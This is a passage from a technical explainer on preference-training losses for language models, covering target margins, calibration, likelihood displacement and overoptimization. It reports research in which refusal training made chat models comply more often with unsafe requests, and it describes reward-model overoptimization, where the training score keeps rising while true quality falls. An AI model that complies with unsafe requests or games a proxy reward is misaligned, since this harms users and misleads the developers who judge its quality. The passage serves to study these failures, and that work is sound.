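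Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with problems small enough to solve exactly. In one, there are two responses, the reference model is equally likely to write either, and everyone prefers A. IPO's best model then writes A with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% when beta is 1 and 99.3% when beta is 0.1. DPO's best model always writes A, whatever the value of beta.

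They also trained small models on three responses with one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always choosing A, for every beta they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when beta was large.

The three-response example also shows how graded margins can come from ungraded labels. IPO's target for each label is 0.5, but A's lead over C has to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, so the three margins can't all be 0.5. The best compromise is one-third for A over B, one-third for B over C and two-thirds for A over C. The best and worst responses end up furthest apart, even though no annotator reported how strong a preference was. This only works if a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt, and public datasets rarely do.

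For an isolated pair with one label, IPO's target margin is always 0.5. IPO therefore avoids DPO's infinite margin, but it is no more sensitive to preference strength, because its graded target, $\tfrac12(2p-1)$, depends on the vote share $p$, which the data don't contain.

### How far the argument applies to language models

In these small problems, each response has its own adjustable number, so training can fit every label exactly. A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs. If it can't distinguish between a hundred similar pairs, it has to give them similar margins, and the loss is lowest at the log-odds of their combined votes. If the longer answer won 80 of those pairs, the best margin in its favour would be 1.39, even though each pair has a single label. Margins keep growing only to the extent that the model can memorise individual labels or learn rules that separate every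 winner from every loser.

Margins also grow toward infinity slowly. A pair with margin $m$ has weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$. If each step widens the margin in proportion to that weight, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Real training runs stop while the margin is still finite, so its size depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps, which are unrelated to the annotators.

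Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can limit the damage. They also suggest that RLHF may be less exposed in practice, although its theoretical solution is the same as DPO's, because developers regularize the separate reward model. This keeps the model from reaching the infinite rewards that unanimous labels would imply, and with modest rewards the penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

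Tests on language models don't clearly favour a bounded target. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with several losses and a wide range of betas, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The best win rates were similar for all the losses, although the squared loss did best with a beta of about 1 and most of the others with about 10. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tuned DPO and IPO separately and found DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures win rate with a language model as judge.

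One reason for the similar results may be that the losses have nearly the same shape while the model is close to its reference. For small margins, Tang and colleagues approximate each smooth loss by a quadratic curve. For a single label, the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

which has its minimum at a margin of 2. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves much like a squared loss with a target of 2, and the missing minimum matters only once margins are large. The same approximation explains why DPO needs a higher beta than IPO to stay equally close to the reference model.

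A fixed target can be too small for some pairs, because some need more change from the reference model than others. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. With a beta of 0.1, meeting IPO's target of 0.5 raises the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 5. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 8, the trained model still favours it by 3.

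### SimPO's offset and length normalization

SimPO has no reference model, so the quantity in its loss isn't a margin in the sense used for DPO. It compares the average log-probability per token:

$$s = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s-\Delta)$. The offset calculation carries over with $s$ in place of $m$, so with an offset of 1 the target for $s$ is 2.15 if 80% of annotators prefer A, and a pair with one label has no finite target.

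Dividing a response's total log-probability by its length is called length normalization. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so total log-probabilities favour short responses. For example, a 50-token response with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token has a total of −50, while a 300-token response with an average of −0.8 has a total of −240. The short response scores much higher on the total, but the long one scores slightly higher on the average.

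DPO needs this correction less, because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels much of the effect of length. Some of the effect remains because the changes made in training also add up over tokens. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 3 to the total for a 300-token response and 0.5 for a 50-token one, so a long chosen response can build up a margin through tiny per-token changes. Zhao and colleagues found that adding length normalization to DPO made the trained models' answers shorter at every beta they tried. Normalization also changes what a margin means, because two pairs with equal totals get different margins if their responses differ in length.

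The role of SimPO's offset is less clear than its usual name, the "target reward margin", suggests. When Zhao and colleagues added a constant offset to ordinary DPO, performance fell steadily as the offset grew. They concluded that in SimPO the constant stands in for the missing reference model. The margin inside DPO's loss can be written as

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

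The last term is the lead that the chosen response already had before training. SimPO subtracts $\Delta$ in the same place, as though every chosen response had started with the same lead. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the success of SimPO's offset is not evidence that larger margins are better in general, and we can learn even less from it about whether margins should vary with preference strength.

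### What a target margin means for the model's output

A margin of 1.39 corresponds to an 80% chance that an annotator prefers A. It doesn't mean that the model writes A four times for every time it writes B. Beta converts the margin into a change in the odds between the two responses:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A|x)}{\pi_\theta(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\; e^{m/\beta}$$

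At DPO's target, $e^{m/\beta}$ is $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the reference model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained model writes A about a million times as often as B. Raising beta to 0.5 reduces the factor to 16. With the same even reference model, the trained model splits 80:20 only when beta is 1.

When beta is 0.1, IPO's target of 0.3 for the same vote multiplies the odds by only about 20. Even a unanimous vote multiplies them by at most about 150.

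The odds are lopsided because the objective rewards pleasing annotators rather than imitating their votes. If 80% of people prefer A, a model that always writes A gives 80% of them the response they prefer. A model that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time does so for only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The penalty keeps the model from always writing A, but it is weak at a beta of 0.1. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model would produce the same odds.

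In long texts, small changes to each token can also add up to a factor of a million. If A and B each have 200 tokens, the model can reach it by making each token of A about 3.5% more likely and each token of B about 3.5% less likely, which would be hard to notice in any one word.

A large shift in odds can still leave the chosen response unlikely in absolute terms. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a negligible chance can remain negligible.

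An experiment with Pythia-1B, a small language model, confirmed this. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On unseen examples, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write any valid routes.

### How well do implicit rewards rank responses?

A target margin is the margin a pair in the dataset would have at the end of training. Whether margins track preferences more widely depends on how the implicit reward treats responses it has not seen. The same paper tested this by training implicit reward models and explicit ones, which are separate models with a scoring layer, on the same data with the same loss. It started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a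 set of mathematics problems.

The tests covered new examples from the same dataset, examples with similar content in different wording, and examples from other subjects. The table gives accuracy and the average size of the reward gap between two responses. The gap is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards so that models with different reward scales can be compared.

| Training data and test | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Gap, explicit | Gap, implicit |
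|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat: different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat: different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics: same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics: different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Mathematics: different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

After training on chat, the implicit rewards did better than the explicit models on mathematics and code, but they were sensitive to wording. After training on mathematics, their accuracy fell from 97.2% on the same dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing, on another set of mathematics problems, while the explicit models improved slightly.

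The size of the margins is no safer a guide to accuracy. The chat-trained implicit models were less accurate on their own dataset than on other subjects, even though their average margin was larger on their own dataset (0.81 against 0.73). A model with wider margins on one kind of data is therefore not necessarily more reliable on it. The comparison doesn't show that any particular margin was too large, because the tests use different pairs.

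A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses agreed while the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit margins had reversed sign on nearly every pair, although the meaning was the same.

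The paper attributes this to how the two rewards change in training. An explicit reward is computed from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token leaves less for the others that could fill the same position. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it can make "Certainly" less likely, which lowers the reward of a response that starts with "Certainly" but means the same thing.

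Any choice of loss is limited in what it can achieve, because a method could reach exactly the right target on every training pair and still assign unrelated margins to paraphrases of those pairs. People's strength of preference between two answers usually stays about the same when the answers are paraphrased, but an implicit margin may change.

### Are the margins calibrated?

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. To test its size, one can group unseen pairs by $\sigma(m)$, the modelled probability, and count votes. Among pairs where $\sigma(m)$ is about 0.8, the response the model favours should win about 80% of the votes. One vote per pair is enough to check this on average, but checking an individual pair would take many votes on that pair.

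Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Calibrated Preference Learning* on reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses. They turned each model's four scores into probabilities with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that handles more than two options, and measured the calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often it is right.

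Models with low calibration error tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest on safety and staying on topic, and weakest on mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an otherwise good response.

This evidence is about reward models in general, not DPO margins. The benchmark also marks one response as correct, so a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.8. DPO's target represents the share of people who would prefer a response, which the benchmark doesn't test.

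A claim that DPO harms calibration comes from *Know When You're Wrong*, in which Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured something else again: how confident a model is that its own answer is correct. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability the model gave to its answer. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was right and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with DPO, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers. The results are averages over seven tasks:

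| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

AUROC here is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one. It fell after DPO, most sharply on school mathematics problems, from 0.773 to 0.629. But calibration error also fell, which is an improvement.

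Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to the model's higher accuracy, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it is right more often. That may not be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points while the error fell by 4.6. DPO didn't raise the starting model's calibration error, but it left the model much less calibrated than supervised fine-tuning did and made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a model that hasn't.

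A model's confidence in an answer and its margin between two responses involve different probabilities, so poor confidence doesn't imply poor margins. For example, a model can be certain that Paris is the capital of France and have a margin near zero between two ways of saying so.

Any direct test of margins would also have to convert them into probabilities with the formula that matches the loss. An IPO model that had reached its target on a unanimous pair would have a margin of 0.5. The logistic function turns that into 62%, which would make the model look badly underconfident. The conversion implied by IPO's target is to add 0.5 to the margin, which gives the correct 100%.

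## How can the margin grow while the preferred response becomes less likely?

The margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls further than that of the chosen one. In the first worked example, the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one, and beta is 0.1. Suppose training lowers these log-probabilities to −45 and −60. The implicit rewards are then −0.5 and −1.8, so the margin is 1.3, even though the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response.

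This change lowers the DPO loss on the pair to 0.24, compared with 0.47 in the earlier example, where the chosen response became seven times more likely.

Real training runs can follow the same pattern. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked average log-probabilities while training GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs of dialogue responses:

| Pass over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
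|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but the chosen response often becomes less likely in ordinary runs too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the preference loss. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must gain what the chosen ones lose. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

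### Probability can move to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which displacement occurs. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

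| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
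| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A fall in the preferred response's probability is sometimes harmless, as when a model switches from "Yes" to "yes" and so gives the same answer. The fall was harmful when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings. Models trained to prefer "No" over "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

Displacement can occur without limited model capacity, training on many pairs or long responses, or fine-tuning before DPO, all of which were proposed as causes in earlier work. The experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, and the results were similar for models that had skipped the fine-tuning. They were also similar with IPO, so a finite target margin doesn't prevent displacement.

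### Why similar responses are the problem

At each step, a language model summarizes the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This score is called an inner product, and it is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

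To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's. The shift also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points that way. A made-up example with two-number lists shows what can go wrong. The first number runs from negative to positive answers and the second measures emphasis. No minus Never is (1, −1), so a shift of that size changes the scores as follows:

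| Token | Unembedding | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |

"No" gains 2 points on "Never", as intended. But "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. Training pushes the chosen token's log-probability down harder when its unembedding has a larger inner product with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

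For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The score simplifies an exact result in which each inner product has its own coefficient. Most of the coefficients were positive in practice, so Razin and colleagues set them all to one.

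To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public datasets and trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but that count didn't predict displacement.

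In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra rejected token tends to raise the score. The score therefore partly measures length, and Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version to filter data.

### Training to refuse can make a model comply

The same problem appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

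The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and here too probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, which in this case was compliance. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the drop.

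Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term to the loss that rewards the chosen response's log-probability also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering stopped working once the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so it required discarding most of this dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes a less wasteful approach that treats pairs like the discarded ones as noisy comparison signals instead of training directly on a margin between the two responses.

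A preference between two adequate refusals is probably weak, yet DPO trains the model to widen the margin on such a pair just as it does when one response is a refusal and the other is dangerous. This is a reason to take preference strength into account. But a preference between similar responses can also be strong. Two long solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in one digit that makes one of them wrong. An annotator would mark the right one "much better", although the model may represent the two almost identically.

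### Gradient entanglement

Looking at a single training step also helps explain displacement. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses depend on the same parameters, so a step meant to lower the dispreferred response's log-probability can also lower the preferred one's. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient entanglement.

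Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$. For a small step, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) = C\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) = C\,(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, beta and the pair's weight. The gap between the two log-probabilities changes by $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$. With $C = 1$, there are three possible patterns:

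| Squared length of chosen gradient | Squared length of rejected gradient | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The middle row shows likelihood displacement. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which makes this pattern likely when the inner product is large. The last row can also be a problem because the rejected response becomes more likely. If that response is unsafe, the model becomes more dangerous even though the margin grows.

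Shared wording makes the inner product larger. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". DPO makes "Positive" more likely and "Negative" less likely. It also pushes the score of each later word up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The size of each push is one minus the word's current probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. The two contexts are so similar that both pushes act largely on the same parameters, and the larger downward push makes "sentiment" less likely in both responses.

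Yuan and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 small on four versions of the sentiment task. The chosen response became more likely only when it was a single word. Its probability fell further when more words followed the one that differed between the two responses. A longer response can therefore become less likely overall even though training raises the probability of the one word that makes it right.

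If the two responses in a pair are identical, their gradients cancel out and training on the pair changes nothing. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pair in UltraFeedback, where both responses were "Female." The preferred response can become less likely when the two gradients overlap heavily but aren't equal.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also raised the likelihood of responses with similar meanings. In training on many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement.

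Late in training, pushing down the rejected response may also make the preferred one less likely. A step that lowers a token's log-probability raises the scores of all other tokens at that position in proportion to their current probabilities. A token at 0.9 gains 18 times as much as one at 0.05, so probability concentrates on tokens that were already likely. At the first token where the two responses differ, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect, but after that the contexts differ and the cancellation is no longer exact. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this squeezing and uses it to explain why chosen responses decay after prolonged DPO training, when the rejected ones are already very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where outputs that were already highly likely gained probability while both the chosen and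 rejected responses lost it.

### Holding up the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to penalize any fall in the chosen response. DPO-Positive, one of the losses that Yuan and colleagues analyse, does this by subtracting a penalty from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}\right)\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. In the opening example, its log-probability fell by 5, so with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 the penalty is 2.5. This lowers the margin from 1.3 to −1.2 and raises the loss from 0.24 to 1.46. Yuan and colleagues found that chosen responses consistently gained probability under DPO-Positive and other losses that explicitly support them. One drawback is that the developer has to tune an extra setting, $\lambda$.

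Cal-DPO controls both ends of the margin. In addition to a logistic loss on the pair, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add squared penalties that pull the chosen response's implicit reward towards 0.5 and the rejected one's towards −0.5. They compared several methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's output to the chosen response in the dataset:

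| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

Trying to keep the chosen response likely didn't reliably improve the win rate. The supervised term lowered it on both tasks, and DPO-Positive raised it on one task and lowered it on the other. Cal-DPO did best, though its own developers ran the comparison.

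Cal-DPO's gains were larger in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues suggest that displacement is more harmful in mathematics because the chosen responses are very likely to be correct. That is plausible, but Cal-DPO also limits how far the rejected response falls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the chosen response likely.

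Cal-DPO has a drawback for measuring strength: its squared terms push every pair toward the same margin of 1. At a beta of 0.1, they also push the model to make each chosen response about 150 times more likely, even if it was only the better of two bad answers. The method allows numerical scores in place of the reward targets 0.5 and −0.5, so a developer with graded data could in principle set different targets for different pairs. But those targets would also fix the absolute level of each reward, which can't be determined from comparisons within a pair.

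DPO-Shift instead weakens the push against the rejected response. It multiplies that response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below one before subtracting it. In the opening example, an $f$ of 0.9 reduces the lead from 1.3 to 1.12. Yang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, if the two gradients have a positive inner product, one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO would. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in the model they checked. But DPO-Shift also shrinks the margin and ranks responses less accurately.

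Their results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 10, show this trade-off. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with an $f$ of 0.9 and 6.12 with an $f$ of 0.5. The small gain at 0.9 may be noise, since the score at 0.95 was only 6.44, but the loss at 0.5 is larger and also appeared with Qwen 2-7B. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text.

DPO-Shift had a much clearer effect on likelihood. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens. On unseen chosen responses, perplexity was 4.5 after DPO-Shift with an $f$ of 0.95, and 19.0 after DPO. They also reported that DPO-Shift had higher win rates than DPO when $f$ was close to one, but their judge scored responses on closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

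Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to DPO's derivation. They prove that the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only responses in the dataset. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Each response adds $t\log t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability, and this term is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37.

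In this second problem, moving probability to responses outside the dataset carries no penalty. If at least one of them has a reward as high as those in the dataset, the optimal model makes every response in the dataset, including the chosen one, at most 37% as likely as before. The DPO loss therefore can't rule out such a solution, though this doesn't prove that ordinary training will find one.

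Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. In effect, a response's beta rises as its probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, and 4.21% did under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still fell on average under SquaredPO, but much less. After one pass, the win rate against the starting model was 51.8% for DPO and 50.8% for SquaredPO, a gap within the margin of error. The researchers hadn't tuned SquaredPO's settings.

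### Is a falling likelihood harmful?

Some decline is to be expected, according to *From r to Q* (2024). Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

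The average must therefore fall below zero once the trained model differs from its reference. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and training raises A, the better answer, to 90%. The log-ratios are 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, which average −0.51, even though training only shifted probability from the worse answer to the better one.

In the accompanying experiments, the chosen responses' rewards fell when fine-tuning came before DPO, and stayed above zero when it didn't. But prior fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found displacement without it. The equation doesn't show where the probability goes, and *From r to Q* itself warns that DPO may lower the likelihood of all the training data and raise that of responses unlike any in it.

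In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the decline hurts quality. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries and compared GPT-4 win rates with the average implicit reward of unseen chosen responses. Win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell once the decline passed a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement.

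The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but "necessary" is too strong. Win rate and likelihood both change as training moves the model away from the reference model, so the early rise doesn't show that one caused the other. Cal-DPO kept the chosen responses' implicit rewards positive during training on Reddit summaries and still beat DPO.

Whether a decline matters probably depends on how good the chosen response was. Many different summaries can be good, so a model that becomes less likely to produce one may become more likely to produce a better one. When a task has only one correct action, there may be no better alternative. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) used 16 DPO configurations to train agents that call software tools. The sign of the chosen responses' reward was a better guide to which saved model to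 use than the margin or the ranking accuracy.

### Does matching the margin to strength help?

Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged. Suppose that 1.3 is exactly the right margin for a pair that annotators marked "much better", and beta is 0.1. All three of these models reach it:

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Effect on chosen response |
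|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −8 | 1.3 | about 150 times more likely |
| −5 | −18 | 1.3 | about 150 times less likely |
| −50 | −63 | 1.3 | practically impossible |

A method could therefore match every margin to the strength of the preference and still produce a model that writes none of the chosen responses. To detect this, a developer has to track the implicit reward of the chosen responses separately from the margin and read what the model writes.

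Giving strong preferences a larger offset could make displacement worse. An offset raises a pair's weight in the gradient without changing the direction of the pair's update. A larger offset therefore makes the chosen response's probability fall faster if the pair's gradients are entangled so that each step lowers it, and rise faster if each step raises it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) similarly notes that SimPO's offset keeps the update strong even when the chosen response already has the higher score.

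*SimPO* (2024) ran the most relevant test, varying a single offset applied to every pair. Larger offsets improved accuracy on unseen pairs but lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell as the offset grew. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also found that chosen and rejected rewards both trended down under AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO with a changing offset, but it didn't compare offsets of different sizes.

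Neither experiment matched offsets to human grades, so they don't show whether strong pairs would have more displacement than weak ones. A large offset may cause little displacement when a strong preference is between very different responses, such as a refusal and a dangerous answer. The risk is greater for pairs like the two mathematics solutions that differ in one digit, where a strong grade would put a large offset between responses the model can barely distinguish. A direct test would group pairs by grade and compare the chosen responses' implicit rewards in each group with and without the offsets.

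## When does widening the gap make responses worse?

Training on preference pairs usually improves a model's responses at first and then makes them worse, even as the training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully, using separate reward models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

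They measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The square root is convenient because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had also found that reward rises roughly in a straight line with $d$ for much of training. For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the starting model followed

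$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. At $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance, the formula puts the model back where it started. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model, on the other hand, peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

### Why it was a surprise in DPO

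When RLHF makes responses worse, the usual explanation is that the language model keeps generating new responses, some of them unlike anything the reward model was trained on, and the reward model wrongly scores some of these highly. DPO has no separate reward model, and the language model generates no responses during training, so it looks like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

Early results for DPO were encouraging. *Direct Preference Optimization* compared 22 training runs on a sentiment task where the true reward was known. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward.

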